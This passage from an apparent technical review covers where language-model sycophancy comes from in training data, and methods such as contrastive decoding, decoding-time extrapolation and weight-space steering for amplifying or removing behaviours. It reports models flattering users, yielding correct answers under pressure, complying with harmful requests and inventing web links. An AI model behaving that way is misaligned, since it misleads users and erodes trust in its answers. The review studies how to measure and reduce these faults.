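The same ranking method failed to reduce sycophancy in Olmo 3. The models and datasets differ, but the contrast suggests a practical test. If removing the most suspicious pairs reduces a behavior much more than removing random ones, the data contain explicit examples of it. If not, the signal may be spread across the data, or the model may already have had the behavior.

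*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Rosser and Lee, July 2026) gives evidence for the last possibility. Rosser and Lee tried to filter seven behaviors out of a small sample of Olmo 3's SFT data, including bold text, political lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. Filtering clearly affected only refusal. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained wording about feelings or concerns being valid, but removing the 10% of documents ranked as most responsible did not make the phrase any rarer in the model's responses. Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the behaviors, though not refusal. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned an assistant character that included these habits, and that almost any SFT data brings it out.

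That explanation does not fully account for Olmo 3's sycophancy. If preference training merely brought out an existing habit, reversing the labels should not have cut the rate to 0.6%. But this result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model trained on reversed labels was badly damaged. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 56% to 39%, and about a fifth of its answers contained no readable choice.

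### Remedies in the data

Using more generators is the cheapest remedy, since it needs no judge. Curci and colleagues ranked nine models by benchmark scores, sorted them into three tiers and drew each pair from two different tiers. The table compares the average change in seven benchmarks, in points:

| Trained model | Single pairs, average | Mostly the same models, pooled | Nine models | Judged data |
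|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The pooled column is the best test of diversity because it changes little besides how the models are combined. Its gain over single pairs averages only about 0.2 points. The nine-model dataset usually did better still, but it also used different generators, so diversity may not explain the whole improvement. Most of that improvement was in instruction following, where scores rose by 2 to 9 points.

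The evidence favors judged pairs. Training on Dolci's judged half raised Olmo 3's sycophancy rate by about 9 points, compared with more than 20 for the Qwen half. In Tülu 3 8B, whose preference data are all judged, the rate fell from 11% to 7% during DPO. But judged pairs can still teach unwanted behavior, as the OLMo 2 data did with harmful compliance. A judge that scores responses on instruction-following may rate one higher for obeying a harmful instruction.

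Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy. Their results support this, since pairing Qwen3 32B with Qwen3 14B raised the student's sycophancy rate by only 3 points. They did not test whether closely matched teachers still improve the student's other abilities. A developer would also have to know which traits to match.

Targeted changes work best on explicit examples. Bhalla and colleagues reduced harmful compliance most consistently by changing the reward instead of the data. They subtracted a multiple of a score for the unwanted concept from the reward, so the model gained nothing from expressing it. This increased refusals of harmful requests while keeping much of DPO's improvement on other tests.

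Narrower behaviors were harder to fix. After DPO on Dolci, Llama 3.1 8B praised users who asked profound-sounding but meaningless physics questions, and it invented web links when asked about sensitive topics. The best interventions reduced both behaviors on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically reliable. Concepts also overlap, so training the model to use less of one kind of formatting, such as bold text, usually reduced other kinds too. Goodfire plans to rewrite the preference pairs responsible for unwanted behaviors and check what the new versions would teach before training on them, but has not yet reported results.

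### How much sycophancy comes from earlier training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that most sycophancy predates preference training. They tested whether checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B abandon correct answers when challenged, adopt the user's opinions, and protect the user's self-image when giving advice. In all nine combinations of model and test, the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

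Three of those four increases were in Olmo 3, whose scores went up on every test:

| Test of Olmo 3 7B | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Adopting the user's opinions | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

The first test is the closest to the one Blank and colleagues used, but its SFT score is about five times as high. Its challenges escalate from a simple rebuttal to arguments and citations, which is much stronger pressure than "Are you sure?" In Blank and colleagues' data, the SFT checkpoint gave in almost every time the user named a wrong answer, so DPO could not raise that rate much.

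The two studies are therefore compatible. Olmo 3 was already very sycophantic under strong pressure before preference training, and the training then made it give in more often to weak pressure. Filtering or balancing the preference pairs could undo that increase, but would not fix the larger problem of sycophancy under strong pressure.

Yang and colleagues also scored the training data along a direction in each model's activations that tracks sycophancy. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets, and Olmo 3's SFT stage used about 17 times as many examples as its preference stage. But the scores are correlations, and the larger number of examples doesn't prove that SFT contributed more, because preference training on a contrast between responses can change a model more than imitation does. Chosen responses also scored higher than rejected ones in all three families,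 so the preference data did favor sycophancy. Much of the SFT data came from larger models that had themselves had preference training, and Yang and colleagues could not determine how much of the sycophancy in the data came from that earlier training.

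## Subtracting a weaker model's predictions during generation

Preference training uses the difference between two models to permanently change the weights of a third. A developer can instead apply that difference while the model is writing, with no further training or change to the weights. The developer can adjust the strength of the correction for each answer, but has to run two models instead of one.

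### Contrastive decoding and its cutoff

Li and colleagues called their version contrastive decoding. For each new token, it works as follows:

1. The strong model and the contrast model each compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
2. The program discards any token whose probability under the strong model is less than a tenth of that model's top probability.
3. It scores each remaining token by its log-ratio, log(strong/contrast).
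4. It adds the highest-scoring token to the text and starts again.

In their experiments, the program kept the five best partial texts at each step instead of committing to one.

The cutoff in step 2 may look like a detail, but the method fails without it. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens:

| Token | Strong model | Contrast model | Log-ratio | Passes the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.18 | Yes |
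| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.10 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.199 | 0.29999 | −0.41 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 4.61 | No |

The fourth token has by far the highest log-ratio, although the strong model gives it a probability of only 0.001. This is because the contrast model gives it an even lower probability, and the log-ratio measures only relative change. The cutoff is a tenth of 0.5, or 0.05, which removes the fourth token and leaves the second with the highest log-ratio.

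Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, so some absurd token nearly always has a huge ratio. In one example from Li and colleagues, the strong model gave "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, but that was about 37,000 times the contrast model's probability. When they removed the cutoff, the score for resemblance to human writing fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

The cutoff also prevents errors when the next token is obvious. After the letters "unic", both models give a probability of about 0.99 to the token that completes "unicorn". The log-ratio for that token is therefore almost zero, and without the cutoff many wrong tokens would score higher. With the cutoff, another token would need a probability of at least 0.099 to be considered, but all the other tokens together have only about 0.01. Whenever the strong model gives one token a probability above about 0.91, that token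 is the only candidate and the contrast model has no effect.

### What the subtraction fixes, and which answers it can lose

Repetition is the clearest example of a fault that subtraction removes. Li and colleagues scored repetitive text, ordinary samples and human writing on Wikipedia topics. The average log-probability per token was −0.79 for the repetitive text and −3.20 for the human text, so a search for the most probable text will choose repetition. The average log-ratio, which subtracts the weak model's log-probability from the strong model's, reversed the order, with 0.21 for the repetitive text and 0.62 for the human text.

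Human raters preferred the method's text for coherence 2.6 times as often as they preferred text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws at random from the most likely tokens. They preferred it for fluency 1.4 times as often.

The method worked less well for summarization. When a small summarization model served as the contrast, the resulting summaries overlapped less with human-written ones than the large model's most likely summaries did. Li and colleagues explain that both models' most likely summaries were already good, so there was little to gain from avoiding the small model's.

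In *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, Chang, Peng and colleagues prove that the method can be viewed as a linear extrapolation toward the logits of a huge, hypothetical model. They warn that this extrapolation can prevent the method from outputting the most obvious answers to factual questions.

For example, suppose the strong model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.80 as the capital of Australia and "Melbourne" 0.10. If the contrast model gives them 0.40 and 0.30, the ratios are 2 and 0.33, so subtraction favors the right answer. But if the contrast model has also learned the capital and gives them 0.78 and 0.02, the ratios are about 1.03 and 5, so subtraction selects "Melbourne", which passes the cutoff. Subtraction therefore helps with facts that only the strong model has learned, but it can cause errors on some facts that both models have learned.

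### Extrapolation as a weaker anchor

Contrastive decoding uses the strong model's own probabilities only for the cutoff. A gentler rule keeps them in the score and adds a multiple of the difference. For a policy π and the reference model π₀ it started from, the rule is

> π_w ∝ π₀ · (π/π₀)^w

Setting w to 0 gives the reference model, and setting it to 1 gives the trained policy. Values above 1 extrapolate beyond the policy in the direction that training took. If the policy's logits are h and the reference model's are h₀, the program uses the logits h + (w − 1)(h − h₀).

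Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, prove that this has the same effect as changing the KL anchor and retraining. If the policy is the optimum for a reward r at strength β, then π/π₀ = exp(r/β)/Z. Raising this to the power w gives exp(wr/β)/Z^w. The factor Z^w is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, leaving

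> π_w ∝ π₀ · exp( r / (β/w) )

This is the optimum for the same reward at strength β/w. In the earlier three-answer example, the optimum at β = 1 has probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Applying the rule with w = 2 gives 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, which is the optimum at β = 0.5.

As w grows, the anchor's influence approaches zero and probability concentrates on the answer with the highest reward. Contrastive decoding between a policy and its reference applies this limit one token at a time, so only the cutoff keeps the text close to what a model would normally write.

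### Why the match is only approximate

The proof concerns whole answers, which are far too many to list. In practice, the program applies the rule to each token's probabilities and rescales them at every step, which gives a different result.

Suppose an answer starts with X or Y, and the policy and the reference both give each opening a probability of 0.5. X has one continuation. Y has a good one and a bad one, to which the reference gives 0.5 each and the policy gives 0.9 and 0.1. With w = 2, applying the rule to the three whole answers raises the probability of starting with Y to 62%, because Y leads to the answer whose probability training raised most. Applying the rule token by token leaves Y at 50%, because both models give the first token the same probabilities. The rule has an effect only after the model has written Y, when it raises the probability of the good continuation from 90%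 to 99%.

The exact rule divides all answers to a prompt by the same constant, but the token-by-token rule divides by a separate constant at each step, and the product of these constants varies from answer to answer. This variation causes an error, which disappears at w = 1 because the constants all equal 1. Error also arises because real training never reaches the exact optimum for its β.

Liu and colleagues tested how closely extrapolation matches retraining, using a model trained to summarize forum posts at β = 0.1. They compared extrapolation at w = 2, 5 and 10 with models retrained at β = 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, respectively. A judge model preferred the extrapolated and retrained models' summaries to the original model's at similar rates. They also measured how often each model assigned a higher probability per token to the better of two summaries, and on this measure the gap between extrapolation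 and retraining widened as w rose. They suggest using extrapolation to find promising values of β and then retraining at those values, which also avoids running two models for every answer.

Extrapolation also does the same harm as a weak anchor. Liu and colleagues trained a small model with a reward for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens. Raising w made more summaries the right length but lowered their overall quality, as did retraining with a smaller β. In another test, they rewarded a model for rewriting lists of arguments as prose without adding claims. At w = 2 it added fewer claims, but at w = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters.

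The best setting can lie between the two checkpoints. For Zephyr-7B, an open chat model trained with DPO at β = 0.1, chat scores were about as high at w = 0.5 as at w = 1. Liu and colleagues then retrained the model at the corresponding β of 0.2. The retrained model matched the original on chat and kept more of the SFT checkpoint's math ability.

### Guiding an image model with a worse copy

Researchers working on images arrived at nearly the same formula. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. At each step, a network called a denoiser estimates the clean image. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* introduces autoguidance, which combines the estimates of two denoisers, the main one, D₁, and a worse one, D₀:

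> D_w = D₁ + (w − 1)(D₁ − D₀)

Here w = 1 means no guidance, and larger values push the image further from the worse model's estimate.

An older method, classifier-free guidance, uses the same formula, but its D₀ is not given the label or text prompt. The two denoisers differ in their task as well as their quality, so guidance makes images match the prompt better but also more alike. In autoguidance, both models receive the same prompt, and D₀ differs only in being smaller and less trained.

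Training penalizes a diffusion model heavily for giving a real image almost no probability, so a model with limited capacity spreads its probability too widely, over broken images as well as real ones. A weaker copy spreads its probability even more widely, in roughly the same places. The ratio of the stronger model's probability to the weaker model's therefore tends to fall as an image becomes less realistic. Subtracting the weaker model's predictions moves the image toward a higher ratio, and so back toward realistic images. Where the two models' predictions are similar, the correction is close to zero.

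*Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* reports these scores for one model on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, where lower is better:

| Guide | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.56 |
| A model without the label (classifier-free guidance) | 2.23 |
| A smaller copy, fully trained | 2.13 |
| A copy of the same size, trained for less time | 1.51 |
| A smaller copy, trained a sixteenth as long | 1.34 |

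Undertraining the guide helped much more than shrinking it. This is encouraging for using an earlier checkpoint as the guide, because it is an existing full-size, undertrained copy of the model.

### Compatible faults and a large enough gap

For autoguidance to work, the weaker model's faults have to be compatible with the main model's. The deliberate damage described earlier was a test of this. It came in two kinds, dropout, which disables a random share of a network's internal units, and noise added to the images the network received:

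| Damage to the main model | Damage to the guide | Main model alone | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% dropout | 10% dropout | 4.98 | 2.55 |
| 10% more noise | 20% more noise | 3.96 | 2.56 |
| Dropout | Noise | 4.98 | No improvement |
| Noise | Dropout | 3.96 | No improvement |

Guidance repaired the model completely when the damage was matched, but no amount of guidance helped when it was mismatched, so the best setting was w = 1 (no guidance).

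A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the main model's estimate is off by an error e and the guide's by 2e. The guided estimate is then off by

> w·e − (w − 1)·2e = (2 − w)·e

which is zero at w = 2. The best weights in the two matched tests were 2.25 and 2.00, close to this prediction. If the guide instead has an unrelated error f, the guided estimate is off by w·e − (w − 1)·f. Guidance then enlarges the original error and adds a new one.

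The other condition is that the gap in quality must outweigh the random differences between separately trained models. If the guide's systematic error is k times the main model's, canceling the main model's error takes a weight of w = k/(k − 1). That is 2 when the guide's error is twice as large, but 11 when it is only 10% larger. Guidance also amplifies chance errors. If these are independent and equally large in the two models, the combined chance error is √(w² + (w − 1)²) times as large as either, or about 2.2 times at w = 2 and 15 times at w = 11. A guide nearly as good as the main model is therefore a poor choice, even when it makes the same kinds of systematic errors.

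An advantage of using checkpoints from one run is that any chance error they share stays the same size, because the formula adds w times the error and subtracts (w − 1) times the same error.

But an earlier checkpoint may fail the compatibility condition. The paper warns that developers often train large image models in stages with different data, so two snapshots from different stages may differ in more than quality. Language models have the same problem whenever the contrast model comes from before SFT. A base model was trained to continue any kind of text, so it is not just a weaker assistant with the same faults. Subtracting its predictions amplifies whatever post-training changed, which resembles classifier-free guidance more than autoguidance.

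### Amplifying what preference training changed

The checkpoints just before and after preference training are a safer pair for a language model, since both are assistants. In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2025) apply contrastive decoding to them, with the DPO checkpoint as the strong model and the SFT checkpoint as the contrast model. They do this because the KL penalty makes even a perfectly trained policy keep some of the reference model's preferences. The log-ratio of the two checkpoints' probabilities removes those preferences and keeps an estimate of the reward.

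They tested four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on six sets of preference data, using about a tenth of each set for DPO. Reward models trained on much more of the data scored the method's answers above the DPO checkpoint's ordinary answers in 60% to 99% of comparisons, and above answers from a version of extrapolation at w = 4 in 52% to 89%.

For two of the datasets, Skywork and Nectar, Berdoz and colleagues also had a separate judge, from the AlpacaEval test, compare answers to prompts from the same set. The table gives the method's win rate against ordinary answers from the DPO checkpoint:

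| Model | Skywork, reward model | Skywork, separate judge | Nectar, reward model | Nectar, separate judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 72% | 76% | 98% | 76% |
| Llama 8B | 78% | 77% | 99% | 76% |
| Qwen 0.6B | 66% | 73% | 84% | 44% |
| Qwen 4B | 74% | 75% | 85% | 54% |

With Skywork, the two judges roughly agree. With Nectar, the reward model rates the method much more favorably than the separate judge does, and according to the separate judge, the smallest model's answers got worse. We would expect this if the method sometimes exaggerates features that the reward model scores highly and other judges don't. That risk exists because the method behaves like training with almost no anchor. Win rates are also a poor measure of skills such as math and of factual errors that the judge misses.

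Berdoz and colleagues also ran into the problem of obvious tokens. When they searched over several partial answers at once, considering more of them lowered the scores, because a wider search had more ways to override a predictable token. They fixed this by switching off the subtraction wherever the next token was fairly certain, and widening the search then improved the scores.

The improvement can also be trained into a model. They used the method to generate chosen responses, sampled rejected ones from the DPO checkpoint in the usual way, and trained on the pairs. Starting from a tenth of the Skywork preference data, this nearly matched DPO on the full set, without the need to run two models for every later answer.

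### Writing pretraining text with an early checkpoint

Li and colleagues had suggested contrasting early and late checkpoints. Ulm, Du and Snæbjarnarson (2025) tried this in *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* to extend a small supply of training text. They trained models with 100 million weights on about 100 million words and picked the best checkpoint as the strong model. They used it to generate 100 million tokens of new text, with a weaker model as the contrast. They then trained new models from scratch on a mixture of 70% original and 30% synthetic text, and repeated each experiment with ten random starting points.

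The best contrast model was the earliest checkpoint tested, saved after 500 training steps. Text made with it improved the new models' scores on seven tests by an average of 4.9%, relative to training on the original text alone. The improvement was 3.6% with the best smaller contrast model and 3.3% with a copy of the strong model damaged with dropout. In the image results, an undertrained model was also a better guide than a smaller or artificially damaged one.

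| Training text | Average gain | Perplexity (lower is better) | Grammar | Tracking objects through a story | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | – | 24.46 | 71.0 | 27.8 | 53.2 |
| With ordinary samples | 3.0% | 23.56 | 72.1 | 28.1 | 53.2 |
| With samples using only the cutoff | 0.7% | 24.33 | 71.7 | 25.5 | 53.0 |
| With contrastive samples | 4.9% | 23.73 | 71.7 | 30.4 | 53.8 |

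Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text. The third row shows that the cutoff didn't cause the gain, since the cutoff alone did worse than ordinary sampling. Contrastive samples were better for tracking the state of objects through a story, while ordinary samples were better for grammar and for predicting text. This makes sense because a checkpoint from step 500 has already learned much of the grammar, so subtracting its predictions removes some of what a new model needs to see.

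The average gain of 4.9% makes the benefit look broader than it is. Ulm and colleagues averaged relative changes, so tests with small scores count heavily, and over 40% of the average gain comes from a test of how well a model's predictions match human eye movements. Ordinary samples helped nearly as much on that test. The gain in world knowledge is statistically reliable but tiny, and they did not check the synthetic text for factual errors.

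### Suppressing knowledge on purpose

In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) deliberately suppress what both models know, which most of this work does only by accident. A chat model's answers combine knowledge from pretraining with learned instruction-following, and earlier research had found that training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers transfers little of the stronger model's knowledge. Ichinose and colleagues reason that this knowledge is mostly noise for the student model. Their method, CoDIT, has a chat model answer 250,000 real user requests while subtracting its own base model's predictions, which reduces the influence of what the two models share.

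They used three chat models as teachers and trained three base models on each one's answers. For comparison, they also trained students on each teacher's ordinary answers and on the best of five ordinary answers, as chosen by a judge. These are the average scores over the nine combinations:

| Test | Ordinary answers | Best of five | Contrastive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (real user requests) | 45.3 | 46.6 | 48.9 |
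| AlpacaEval 2 | 56.2 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 42.1 | 43.1 | 45.5 |
| MT-Bench (two-turn chats) | 73.7 | 73.3 | 74.5 |

The gains on WildBench and AlpacaEval are consistent, though correcting for length shrinks the AlpacaEval gain from 5.1 points to 3.4. On MT-Bench, contrastive answers produced the best student in only four of the nine combinations. Ichinose and colleagues attribute this to the test's small size, which is reasonable, but they had chosen the cutoff for each teacher by its MT-Bench results, which should have favored their method on that test.

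A judge rated the contrastive answers about as highly as the ordinary ones, so answer quality does not obviously explain why the students improved. Ichinose and colleagues conclude that the contrastive answers expressed the effect of post-training more purely, and they offer some evidence from the weights. To a first approximation, a token's log-ratio measures how much the weight change from post-training raises that token's log-probability. Training a base model on high-ratio tokens should therefore move its weights in a similar direction. They tested this by training the Olmo 3 7B base model on answers from the finished Instruct model and comparing the new weight change with the original one. The cosine similarity was 0.149 with contrastive answers and 0.132 with ordinary ones, where 1 would mean the same direction. Contrastive answers gave the higher similarity, as predicted, but both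 values are low.

That evidence does not establish that the improvement came from removing knowledge. The subtraction also amplifies post-training's style, and all the tests in the table rely on judge models, which may score that style higher. None of the tests measures factual recall directly. Ichinose and colleagues leave to future work reasoning and safety, the areas where a developer would most want to know what the base model's predictions contribute before subtracting them.

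## Subtracting and extrapolating in the weights

Contrastive decoding runs two models for every token. If the two models have the same arrangement of weights, a developer can instead do the subtraction once, on the weights themselves. The result is a single ordinary model that takes no more compute to run than either original.

### Task vectors and negation

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named the basic object. A task vector is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it:

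> τ = θ_after − θ_before

The vector has one entry for every weight in the model. A developer can add any multiple of it to a model with the same architecture, giving θ + λτ, and choose λ by testing on held-out data. A positive λ adds what the fine-tuning taught, and adding several vectors combines their skills. Using a negative λ, called negation, is meant to remove a skill or habit.

Vectors can also form analogies. Ilharco and colleagues used one to make a model that rates the sentiment of Yelp reviews without training on labeled ones. They took the vector for rating Amazon reviews, added the vector for plain Yelp text and subtracted the one for plain Amazon text. This raised the accuracy of T5-base, a small model, from 92.3% to 93.0%. Training on labeled Yelp reviews gave 93.4%.

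For negation, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments that had high toxicity scores, then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. A classifier rated 1,000 generated texts for toxicity, and perplexity on Wikipedia text measured whether the model could still predict ordinary language:

| Model | Toxic texts | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
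| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to make toxic comments less likely | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

Subtracting the bad example worked better on both measures than imitating good ones. Training directly against the toxic comments removed toxic text only by destroying the model's ability to produce language. The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size.

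The GPT-2 result hasn't carried over cleanly to later models. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that plain negation could not effectively reduce toxicity in Llama-2-7B without harming its performance on other tasks. The toxic vector overlapped with vectors from unrelated fine-tuning, so subtracting it also damaged other abilities. The paper's method compares the toxic vector with those of seven other fine-tuned models, trained on material such as physics books and Roman novels, and removes whatever they share. Subtracting only the remainder reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on reasoning and general knowledge.

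### Subtracting a bad fine-tune or moving away from the base

Negation treats the earlier checkpoint as the model worth keeping. The later one is bad, because somebody trained it to be. In the methods that push a model away from its own starting point, the earlier checkpoint is the worse one:

> negation: θ_base − λ(θ_toxic − θ_base)
>
> extrapolation: θ_aligned + α(θ_aligned − θ_SFT)

Negation and extrapolation use nearly the same arithmetic but need different inputs from the developer. For negation, the developer has to identify a fault and collect examples of it, as with an anti-expert in contrastive decoding. Negation mostly preserves whatever fine-tuning on those examples didn't change. Extrapolation needs no examples of a fault, only two checkpoints, but it amplifies everything that changed between them, including tone and length.

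Extrapolation also has better evidence that its direction is good, because training has already moved the weights some way in that direction and a developer can check that the model improved along the way. Nobody has tested the direction that subtraction takes. Subtracting the weight change from training a model to insult people won't necessarily make it polite, so a developer has to measure the effect.

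### Extrapolating past preference training

Zheng, Wang and colleagues introduced the extrapolation formula above, which they called ExPO, in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024). They noticed that averaging the weights of an SFT model and its preference-trained successor usually gives a model of intermediate quality. The successor might therefore itself lie partway between the SFT model and a better one.

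Their justification is a first-order approximation. Let Ω(θ) be how well a model with weights θ satisfies human preferences, and let Δ = θ_aligned − θ_SFT. For a small enough step,

> Ω(θ_aligned + αΔ) ≈ Ω(θ_aligned) + α · ∇Ω(θ_aligned) · Δ

where ∇Ω is the direction in which quality rises fastest. Extrapolation therefore helps if quality is still rising along Δ at the point where training stopped. Zheng and colleagues think this is common, because the KL anchor holds the policy back and preference labels are a noisy signal.

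The approximation doesn't determine how far to extrapolate. If quality along the line follows a parabola that peaks 1.5 times as far from the SFT model as the aligned model is, then α = 0.5 reaches the peak, α = 1 gives the same quality as the aligned model, and any larger α gives a worse model than the aligned one.

ExPO is also closely related to extrapolation during generation. If logits changed in proportion to weights, the new model's logits would be h + α(h − h₀), where h and h₀ are the logits of the aligned and SFT models. This is the decoding rule from the previous section with w = 1 + α, which approximates retraining with the KL anchor's β divided by 1 + α.

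Zheng and colleagues tested ExPO on 12 public chat models with 1.8 to 70 billion weights, trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. For each model, they tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.5 and kept the one whose answers a separate reward model scored highest. For seven of the 12 models, the best value was 0.5, the largest they tried, so a larger value might have scored higher.

All 12 models improved on AlpacaEval 2, by 4.4 points on average. The average gain was 2.1 points after correcting for answer length, so about half of the improvement came with longer answers. Every model also scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Grade-school math scores rose for six models and fell for the other six. Llama-3-8B dropped from 67.3% to 59.6% in math even as its chat scores improved.

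To study when extrapolation works, Zheng and colleagues trained one SFT model with DPO on different shares of the same preference data. The SFT model's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 was 8.7%:

| Share of data used | DPO alone | With ExPO | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% | 25 |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% | 8 |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% | 2.5 |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% | 0.5 |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% | 0.3 |

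A model trained on a fifth of the data and then extrapolated beat one trained on all of it. The paper's published version, *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2025), reports the same result for a model trained for a fifth of the steps. Training seems to find a useful direction well before the model has moved far along it. Training the 20% model with a higher learning rate or for more epochs improved it somewhat, but less than ExPO did, and extrapolation then helped less.

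In the model trained on 40% of the data, even a small α made answers much longer without a lasting improvement in reward. Chosen responses in the data average 319 tokens and rejected ones 277, and Zheng and colleagues suspect the model had learned length as a shortcut. That may be right, but the full data had the same bias, so it doesn't explain why the model trained on all of it did better with ExPO than the 40% model.

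### Contrasting two opposite fine-tunes

A vector made by fine-tuning on bad examples contains the trait along with everything else the model learned from those examples. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, try to cancel the rest by training a second model on the opposite trait. Their method, contrastive weight steering, has four steps:

1. The model answers simple questions twice, once under an instruction to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and once under an instruction to show its opposite.
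2. The developer deletes the instructions and fine-tunes one copy of the model on each set of answers.
3. Subtracting the weights of one copy from those of the other gives the direction, w = θ₊ − θ₋.
4. The developer adds a multiple of w to the model to strengthen the trait, or subtracts it to weaken the trait.

Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights by s + t in the first copy and s − t in the second, where s is the change they share (from learning the format of the questions, for example) and t is the change tied to the trait. Subtracting the second copy's weights from the first's leaves 2t, because the starting weights and s cancel. Real fine-tunes are never such perfect opposites, so some of the shared change will remain.

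Fierro and Roger compared this with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations as it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. On sycophancy tests unlike the training questions, activation steering was weak. Weight steering worked better, especially at changing the content of an answer and not just its tone. They got similar results when they trained a model on arithmetic problems in which the user's suggested answer was always right, then tested it on problems in which the suggestion was always wrong.

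They also tried to restore refusals in a model that had trained only on harmless math problems. They built a refusal direction from a narrow set of obviously harmful questions and tested it on harmful questions phrased like math problems. Weight steering restored refusals, while activation steering based on the same data did not. But ordinary training on a mixture of the math problems and the refusals also generalized surprisingly far, so a developer who can still retrain the model may not need the refusal direction.

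Fierro and Roger caution that their method may steer a model away only from the kinds of misalignment people can detect, and leave subtler kinds in place. To build the direction w, somebody has to describe the trait in an instruction and recognize it in the answers. A fault that nobody has noticed therefore won't be in w unless it happens to accompany one that people have noticed.

### Making the vector without fine-tuning

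Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, skip the fine-tuning. They prompt one model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and average its internal activations in each case. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a steering vector, s. Activation steering would add s while the model runs. Perin and colleagues build it into a weight matrix W:

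> W_new = W + α · s · rᵀ

For an input x, this adds α(r · x)s to the matrix's output, so the size of the push depends on the input. To choose r, they use the singular value decomposition of W, which splits the matrix into separate input directions vᵢ with strengths σᵢ. If μ is the average input, then

> r = Σ sign(μ · vᵢ) σᵢ vᵢ

The signs make r · μ positive, so a positive α pushes the average input toward the trait. The strengths make the added matrix the same overall size as W, so α measures the size of the edit relative to the original weights.

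They then subtracted each kind of vector from models that a prompt was telling to be sycophantic. A judge model scored sycophancy from 0 to 100, and the math scores are for grade-school problems:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | Llama, math | Qwen 2.5 7B, sycophancy | Qwen, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 77.1% | 64.7 | 78.5% |
| Activation steering | 53.7 | 76.3% | 10.9 | 75.6% |
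| Ordinary task vector | 32.3 | 76.7% | 10.5 | 79.8% |
| Contrastive weight steering | 24.9 | 77.6% | 5.8 | 80.4% |
| Training-free vector | 14.6 | 77.0% | 3.1 | 78.7% |

The contrastive version suppressed the trait more than an ordinary task vector did, both here and in tests of two other traits, "evil" and making things up. This supports the idea that canceling shared changes helps. But the contrastive version could have severe side effects. Subtracting the vector for making things up cut Llama's math score from 77.1% to 0.3%, and subtracting the "evil" vector cut Qwen's from 78.5% to 15.7%. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell by only 4 points for Llama and 1 point for Qwen. The original work on weight steering may therefore have missed similar damage, because Fierro and Roger checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests.

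Those collapses may overstate the problem. Perin and colleagues chose each edit's strength for how well it amplified a trait without making the text incoherent, then reversed the sign to subtract the edit. A strength chosen for subtraction might have done less damage.

The training-free vectors never caused a collapse, and in the worst of the six cases the math score fell by 5.9 points. But their effect was smaller on less familiar tests. When Perin and colleagues asked Llama questions on which the user had stated an opinion, subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the rate of sycophantic answers from 95.3% to 92.1% on language technology, from 91.2% to 88.2% on philosophy and from 83.5% to 75.3% on politics. Undoing an instruction to flatter people is apparently much easier than removing the model's own tendency to agree with them.

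### Moving away from the model's own samples

Negation needs a bad model, and there is a way to make one without naming any fault. Training a generative model on its own output reliably makes it worse, a problem known as model collapse. Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, do this on purpose with image models and then move the other way. If θ is the original model and θ_self is the same model after brief fine-tuning on its own images, the new weights are

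> θ_Neon = θ − w(θ_self − θ)

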